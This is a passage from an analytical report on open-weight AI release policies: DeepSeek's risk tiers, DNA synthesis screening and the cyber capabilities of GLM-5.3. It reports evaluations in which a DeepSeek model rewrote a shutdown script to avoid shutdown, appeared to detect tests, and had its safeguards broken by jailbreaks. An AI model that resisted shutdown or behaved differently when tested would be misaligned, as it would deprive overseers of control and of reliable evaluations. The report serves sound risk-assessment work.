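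A strict version of the test would also prevent the rise in the seven-release example, which happens because the rule tolerates small leads. If developers published only models that were no better at dangerous tasks than the best open one, the best score would never go up. Inkling would pass the strict version on the general tests in its model card, but Thinking Machines has not published its weapons and hacking scores, so readers can't check whether it passes on those too. The first open model to reach a new level of dangerous ability could never pass, so its developer would need an argument about absolute risk. Thinking Machines may soon need one as well, since according to Axios it is already training more powerful successors.

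## DeepSeek's release tiers and documented safety margin

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. Like Thinking Machines, DeepSeek compares each new model with those already available, but it uses the comparison only to decide how much scrutiny the model gets. If a model matches the best closed models in a dangerous area, DeepSeek must record a safety margin between the model's risk and a "red line" before publishing the weights. The red line is a level of harm that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable regardless of what its rivals have released.

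The summary had gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. By then journalists had read the summary and users had saved copies. The article gives no reason for the summary's disappearance, and it is unclear whether the policy is in force.

### Separate decisions for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each form of release needs its own approval, so a model approved for hosting isn't automatically approved for download. DeepSeek can therefore host a model first and see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights, a step it cannot reverse.

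The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or people who make important decisions. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control includes self-replication, deception and seeking power.

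In each area, DeepSeek's testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel make the risk acceptable. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes models that can deceive but don't tend to from models that do tend to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but much less useful for published weights, because anyone can fine-tune a model with harmless tendencies to have harmful ones.

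If DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, its testers must repeat the tests with service-side guardrails switched off, since those guardrails won't protect the released model. But the tested model still has its refusal training, which an attacker would remove. Press accounts of the policy do not mention malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without such fine-tuning, a model that refuses many of the questions in a hacking test could get too low a rating.

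### How the tiers work

DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable models and with the leading closed ones, then places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
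| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

At L2, DeepSeek has to prefer safeguards that keep working after release and consider a staged release, though it does not have to carry one out (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

A model can have different ratings in different areas. Suppose DeepSeek has built a model called Heron, and these are the percentages of test questions it answers correctly:

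| Risk area | Heron | Best open model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 66 | 60 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 62 | 71 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 68 | 61 | 67 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 41 | 52 | 58 | L1 |

Heron's average is about 56, below the best open model's 59, so an overall ranking would have put it in L1. But DeepSeek ignores the overall ranking, as 赵 notes, and Heron's L3 rating in manipulation alone blocks publication of the weights unless the company can document a safety margin in that area. Heron would also have to meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could still host the model if it passed the separate assessment for hosting.

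If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability from a finished model is the least convincing option for open weights, because fine-tuning quickly overcame TAR and similar defences.

Heron's rating could also fall without any change to Heron. Suppose six months later a rival publishes a model that scores 70 on manipulation, while the closed frontier has moved to 76. Heron would then be L1 in manipulation, and DeepSeek would no longer need a margin there.

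This is partly reasonable, since an attacker could download the rival's stronger model. L1 also works like the strict version of the marginal-risk test, because any release that raises the best measured score among open models can't be L1 and needs a red-line analysis. But if the best open model has already crossed a red line, a new model just below it can still be L1. DeepSeek's assessors might catch this, because 程 reports that they must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, along with the severity and likelihood of each harm and the sources of uncertainty.

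### What the safety margin has to cover

DeepSeek draws on the general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, now in version 2.0, for its red lines. 观察者网 reports that the framework has five red lines across the four risk areas and describes each by the deployment environment (where a model runs), the threat source (who might cause harm with it) and the enabling capability (what it enables them to do).

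The developer of a hosted model can maintain a safety margin below a red line in all three respects, for instance by refusing suspicious customers and limiting what the model can do. Once the weights are public, nearly all of that margin has to come from the model's lack of capability.

In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues adopt the same red lines, along with "yellow lines" that give early warning. They call for a lower danger threshold for open weights and add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, or how well society can withstand the harm. DeepSeek's red lines come from the general framework and use only the other three dimensions.

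Suppose the committee decides that the red line for manipulation corresponds to a score of 85. Heron scores 68, which leaves a gap of 17 points. Several things have to fit into that gap:

room left = red line − measured score − test error − later improvement − allowance for unknown uses

If the test has 200 independent questions, the standard error of a 68% score is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 200), or 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6.5 points either way, from 61.5% to 74.5%. Subtracting those 6.5 points leaves 10.5 points of the gap. The interval includes both L2 and L3, so the test isn't precise enough to show which tier Heron belongs in.

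More questions would narrow the interval but would not fix a test that measures the wrong skill or fails to bring out the model's full ability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

If DeepSeek's own testers can add 4 points by fine-tuning Heron, 6.5 points of the safety margin are left. If better tools and training methods then give attackers more for their money and add another 2 points a year, only half a point would remain after three years.

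That half point would have to cover every use the testers did not think of, such as combining Heron with another model or using it for a kind of manipulation that no test includes. Nobody can calculate it from test results. The developer could look at how often past assessments missed an important use and how badly, but there are few such assessments.

The 85 is the least certain number in the example, because a red line describes a real-world outcome and someone has to judge which test score corresponds to it. If the correct score were 78, Heron would have no room left after three years, even with nothing set aside for unknown uses.

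### Who can check the margin

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company does not commit to publishing its full analyses of the margin. The policy requires only an internal record. Each model card must state which risk areas DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and give reasons for the release, so readers will learn why DeepSeek thought a model safe enough but may not learn how close it came to a red line.

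A published figure like the 85 above would look more precise than it is, and a detailed analysis could show attackers which skills a model nearly has. But DeepSeek could give the full analysis to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, or publish the size of the margin and the allowances within it without the dangerous details.

Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers twelve developers, concludes that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell whether it has kept them. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54% in the paper's evaluation, three times the median.

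DeepSeek's tiers are easier to check than its safety margin. Its reference models are available to anyone, at least through an API, so an outside laboratory could run its own tests and challenge an L1 rating. Outsiders could not check gpt-oss this way because OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds. However, the models whose release depends on DeepSeek's margin are the most dangerous ones.

The ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It may invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluators to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. This protects the safety evaluations more than the approval decision,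 because some committee members may also want to ship the model.

### Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) showed how much guardrails can change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The evaluators compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

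In one set of tests, the model could edit a script meant to shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Someone who downloads the weights and adds no guardrails would be running the version with the 40% rate.

The 40% is not a reliable forecast of the model's behavior in ordinary use. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model had detected it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, and advises care in interpreting the results. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual or treat the script as a puzzle to solve. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down.

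The evaluators also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. Its current safety margin for loss of control therefore comes from these limits, not from its inclinations. A more capable successor with the same inclinations would have a smaller margin.

Tse and colleagues' open-weight framework, from the same month, leaves out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The fall from 40% to 12% is weak evidence, given the doubts about the test, that it might, at least for users who run the model without guardrails, though a company that downloads the model can add its own. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if the evidence changes.

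In every area tested, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It would therefore probably count as L1 in all of them under DeepSeek's policy, and DeepSeek could publish its weights without a red-line analysis. Yet it beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thinks it may lower knowledge barriers in laboratory troubleshooting. When OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was safe to publish, it relied heavily on that model's weakness at troubleshooting. Fifteen months later, a model can offer some help with troubleshooting and still count as L1, because other open models have improved too.

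The model's refusals would not add much to a safety case for its weights. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its robustness against attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The evaluators tested the model through an API, so their results do not show what effect fine-tuning the weights would have.

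### What European proposals and rules ask for

DeepSeek's policy makes publication the normal outcome for an L1 model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) start from the opposite presumption and propose tiers of access in which a developer opens an advanced model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Under that rule, a developer would have to show that Heron itself was safe enough to publish, even if a stronger model was already available. This is closer to how a safety case works.

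This standard would prevent a dangerous baseline from justifying further releases, but it could also hold back models that add almost no risk. Özcan and colleagues also want governments and developers to invest in technical safeguards and society's preparedness so that more models could meet the standard.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses margins in more detail. This voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act was published in its final form in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, which the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover. Developers who sign up to that chapter must set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, according to a summary of one of its measures in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*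 (2025).

The Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. For open weights, the margin has to cover the loss of nearly all safeguards.

A developer that follows the Code also sends a report on its model to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can examine the reasoning even when the public can't. DeepSeek's policy summary describes no comparable outside check on the margin. The Code is less helpful after a model is published. Özcan and colleagues write that because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

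Even a strict internal policy binds only the company that adopts it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent one with hardly any testing.

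## DNA synthesis screening as a safeguard run by others

If a model is too capable for an inability argument or a safety margin like DeepSeek's, its developer can concede that the model gives useful advice to someone planning a biological attack, but argue that other barriers would still stop the attack. To produce a virus, the attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice.

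A barrier of this kind is an external defence, a protection that the argument relies on but the developer does not run. For cyberattacks the equivalent would be software patching. For biology, the argument might look like this:

- Top claim: publishing the model creates no unacceptable risk of a biological attack, although the model would help with planning one.
  - Materials: the attacker would need synthetic DNA, and suppliers would refuse the order.
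  - Skill: a novice who obtained the DNA anyway would fail in the laboratory.
  - Duration: both barriers will hold for as long as people keep copies of the model.

DNA synthesis screening appeals to publishers of open weights because nobody can remove it by fine-tuning a model. A supplier that screens its orders does so whether the customer used a hosted model, a modified open model or a textbook.

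### How suppliers check an order

Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order. A customer sends the sequence they want, written as a string of nucleotides (the four chemical letters of DNA), to a company that makes and ships it. Scientists have used synthetic DNA to rebuild whole viruses, beginning with poliovirus in 2002. The genetic material cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now, according to the Institute for Progress guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. Price is therefore no longer much of a barrier, but the supplier can still refuse to sell.

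Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of known organisms and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework required finding the closest match to each stretch of 200 nucleotides. An order contained a "sequence of concern" if that match belonged to a federally regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. This exception exists because dangerous organisms share a lot of DNA with harmless ones.

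Screening that compares DNA orders with a list depends on what the list includes. The main US list has only 63 entries, or about 150 with the export-controlled items that apply to foreign orders. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss future AI-generated sequences that resemble nothing on the list.

To vet a customer, staff check publications, employers and sanctions lists. According to a study cited by the Institute for Progress, this costs about $14 per customer when a person does it and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check could take up 7% to 20% of the price. The supplier pays for the check but everyone benefits, and a competitor that skips it can charge less. Even so, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have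 screened voluntarily for more than a decade.

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. The Institute for Progress wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, but does not say how many do now. Some of the evidence on screening is deliberately unpublished because it would show attackers which suppliers to use. That is sensible, but an outside reviewer of a safety case could not then check one of its main premises.

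### What the rules require in late 2026

| | Status | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to recipients of federal life-science funding |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance; a mandate is a stated priority | No one was under a legal duty as of June 2026 |
| European Union | Regulation proposed in December 2025; ministers first debated it in June 2026 | No one yet under EU-wide rules |

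The US policy is the strictest of the three. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the certification requirements. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm the customer's identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

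The 2024 framework let suppliers attest to their own compliance, so independent verification is a considerable improvement. But the policy covers only purchases made with research grants, which someone planning an attack is unlikely to use. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen them all, though they are not required to. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market.

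Other gaps would remain. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use and that some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't begin with synthetic DNA.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets expectations for both groups. The EU's screening proposal is part of a wider Biotech Act and was made partly because national screening rules differ or don't exist, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers operate in countries whose governments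 have not taken up screening.

### How well screening works

The best-known test of the screening software is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science* in October 2025. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but it may still work like the original, which is a problem for software that compares sequences. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, as heise online's *Study* reports, and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands of variants passed undetected.

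The researchers told the software makers, and together they wrote and distributed an update. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

The 3% figure probably overstates the share of working threats that would get through. The variants were only computer predictions, and when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. But the study used design tools from about 2023, and the tools have since improved. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports NIST's concern that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening would not detect.

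The 97% is also a result for software, which protects no one until a supplier installs the update and acts on its warnings. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Its methods were controversial, but Institute for Progress says that several unpublished studies support the general finding, including one its authors worked on. They also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. The fragment is harmless by itself, but its delivery shows that the customer check failed, which better sequence software would not fix.

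### Two buyers with different chances

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that each of them catches 95% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random is stopped with probability

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

So screening stops this buyer 76% of the time. It almost never stops a buyer who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen and orders there, even though the coverage and software are the same for both buyers. If half of all dangerous buyers can identify such a supplier, the system stops 38% of all dangerous buyers, and raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only two percentage points.

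Persistence matters too. The random buyer gets through on the first try 24% of the time, but if nothing happens after a refusal, five tries at random would succeed 75% of the time. Now suppose that half of all refusals end the attempt, because the supplier reports the buyer to the police or the buyer gives up. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.24 / (1 − 0.76 × 0.5) ≈ 0.39.

Reporting a flagged order is therefore about as useful as refusing it, and the new reporting requirement may prove to be one of the most useful parts of the US rules.

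The Institute for Progress argues that screening can deter attackers even if some suppliers don't screen. Attackers who can't tell which suppliers screen risk an investigation with every order, so many will not try. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars, which cut car theft sharply in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. In the Institute's own model of DNA buyers, however, low screening coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50 to 60%. The two cases may differ because car thieves steal repeatedly, so a small risk per theft adds up, whereas someone seeking DNA for an attack may need to succeed only once.

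The argument also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, and the Institute for Progress warns against publishing lists of those that do. However, CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that under the US policy, the health department will maintain a public list of certified suppliers, which researchers need in order to comply. An unlisted supplier may still screen, so attackers will remain uncertain, but less than before.

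An AI safety case also shouldn't assume that buyers choose a supplier at random. The developer has conceded that its model gives good advice, which might include help with that choice.

### Whether practical skill is a further barrier

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on know-how that is hard to get from text. OpenAI's written tests of gpt-oss measured this know-how only indirectly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested it with people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

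Researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

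| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

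About 19 in 20 novices in the trial failed with the best models available, which is evidence that skill was a barrier in mid-2025. Those models included o3, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss had roughly matched on SecureBio's written questions. The trial therefore provides some of the evidence about novices that OpenAI's argument lacked at the time of release.

But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main measure. The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer did. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants received a working laboratory and the DNA fragments they needed. Five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, so the barrier could be overcome without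 AI.

The trial can't show what later models would do for a novice. Hong and colleagues say that it does not estimate the worst case, and that better interfaces, specialised biology models or links to automated laboratories could change the result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the assembly task, a weakness that developers have good commercial reasons to fix. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) have since found that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using specialised biology software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Writing for the Institute for Progress, staff of an organisation that helped fund the trial say they would bet that no later trial of this kind will find so little effect. The trial also studied only novices, and a trained biologist already has much of the skill that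 the participants lacked.

A developer can count the two barriers as separate external defences only if it can show that they don't fail together. If 24% of attackers could get the DNA and 5% of those could do the laboratory work, 1.2% would succeed. But if the same model led its users to a supplier that doesn't screen and doubled their chance of success in the laboratory, 10% would succeed, more than eight times as many. Skilled people are also more likely to know the market, so attackers who pass one barrier will tend to pass the other.

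### Four tests for an external defence

A safety case that relies on somebody else's protection should be able to answer four questions about it.

The US policy on DNA synthesis screening will not be fully in force until October 2027, so anyone who downloads a model in December 2026 will have it for ten months before then. The EU has only a proposal. A developer may cite the screening that suppliers already do, but not the coverage that governments hope to reach. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that effective screening is not on course to be in place before high-risk models are widely available. A developer that can still choose its release date could wait until effective screening is in place.

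Average screening coverage across all DNA orders doesn't show whether screening covers the route an attacker would choose. To judge that, the developer has to assume an attacker who knows about the screening and has the model's help in planning, then work out which suppliers, machines and other sources of material remain open. Screening does poorly against such an attacker because the strictest rules apply to buyers with federal grants, and an attacker can buy without one. It would do better against a careless or impulsive novice, and the developer could reasonably claim that much in a safety case.

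DNA synthesis screening may not last as long as the released weights. The US policy is an executive decision that a later administration can revise, and it calls for a review at least every four years. Technology may also weaken screening without any change in the law. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio write that advances in DNA assembly already make gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may require further patches to screening protocols. They are optimistic about the fixes, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and that, as a funder, Sentinel Bio might then give it lower priority. A developer that relied on screening when it published a model has no similar option, because it cannot recall the weights.

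**Will someone act if screening weakens?** The *Science* study is encouraging because the people who found the fault knew the software makers, who issued an update. In the US, NIST will now test screening software and suppliers, but its duties depend on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. Sentinel Bio knows of no one who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US policy places its obligations on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the AI developers whose models help to design sequences.

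Developers can still influence defences they don't run. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 letter, co-organised by the Foundation for American Innovation, that asked Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. A publisher of open weights could go further and pay for regular tests of DNA suppliers' screening, name in its safety case the body that would respond to a bad result, and promise to withhold its next model until that body had responded. The model it had already published would remain available, so the response would have to restore the screening or put another safeguard in place.

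## GLM-5.3 and the time cyber defenders have to prepare

For cyberattacks, the counterpart of DNA screening is software patching. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and a user has installed the fix, an attacker can't exploit that flaw on the user's machine, no matter which model the attacker has. The developer of an open-weight model that is good at hacking could therefore argue that defenders will have fixed the most dangerous flaws before the weights are public.

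On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. At first, only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons. Anyone can now download the weights from Hugging Face.

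### What Z.AI published about the risk

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed capability results but no safety evaluation. It does not report what the security partners found, name a level of ability that would have stopped the release, or describe any malicious fine-tuning. Its most useful evidence for a safety case is a set of hacking scores that Z.AI presents as an achievement.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | Best closed model in the comparison |
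|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

An exploit is a working way to use a flaw, for instance to run an attacker's code on someone else's machine. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at triggering flaws but was well behind them at building exploits. Under DeepSeek's policy, it would count as L3 on CyberGym and L2 on the exploit tests, so whether the developer needed a documented safety margin could depend on which test was used.

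GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.2 two months earlier. An inability claim based on GLM-5.2's 24.4% on ExploitBench would have held only against people who could not train the model as well as Z.AI. Z.AI writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", which is a good reason for a developer to leave a wide safety margin.

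According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.AI said at the launch that it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.AI's service, so only the refusal training comes with the weights.

### Anthropic's report and the case for the release

On 29 September Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by its own staff. It concludes that GLM-5.3 is highly capable of building complete exploits on its own and that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards on. The analysis also acknowledges that GLM-5.3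 can help defenders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to Claude and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scores 60 on a general index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scores 63 at $2.34. Restrictions on open weights would probably help both Anthropic's sales and OpenAI's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster.

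Outside testers have supported the claim about ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Irregular, a security research firm, ran the released model on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

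Irregular also found that GLM-5.3's memory of its training data may inflate some scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, but that doesn't help it find flaws that were already there. These tests may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 and its closed rivals can find flaws in unfamiliar software. The multi-step attacks are better evidence, because the model had to move through a network and recover from failed approaches.

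Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less informative about the published weights, because attackers can train refusals away.

A search of news coverage found no direct reply from Z.AI to Anthropic's report, so this account of Z.AI's position relies on its launch statements. Z.AI argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, and not only through a few companies with closed models. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also accepted that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

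DeepLearning.AI, which welcomed the release, suggested that the threat might not justify the alarm. It cited a joint US and UK test in July in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Closed models with their safeguards off did so on an average of 20. This result was reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark a month later.

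### The argument from lead time

Even if GLM-5.3 is as capable as Anthropic believes, its release might do limited harm if defenders had time to prepare. The argument is that a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability first, and its developer gives defenders access. The defenders would use it to find flaws, and software makers and users would fix them. Few systems would still have those flaws by the time an open-weight model could find them.

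Project Glasswing is the main attempt to use this lead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

That is a large number of flaws found, but the lead-time argument depends on how many of them users have patched. It also depends on who took part, because other companies, including small ones, benefit from a Glasswing partner's discoveries only if they run software the partner examined and a patch is out.

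The publisher of an open-weight model can't guarantee any of these steps. It relies on a competitor to build the stronger model first and share it with defenders early, and then on thousands of organisations to install the patches.

### How long the lead is

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that closed models led open-weight models in cyber capability by four to seven months. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

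The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February. CAISI independently reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the model's cyber ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of those two.

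The higher figure comes from simulated networks. The one AISI describes in most detail requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

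Both figures may be slightly too long, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models. The lead also seems to be shrinking. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

Epoch AI's October estimate, reported by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. It uses a cyber version of the group's capabilities index, which combines results from different tests into one score. The cyber lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability. A third method rates tasks by how long they take human professionals. A study using that method found GLM-5, an earlier Z.AI model, 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's repost of the newsletter *Import AI*.

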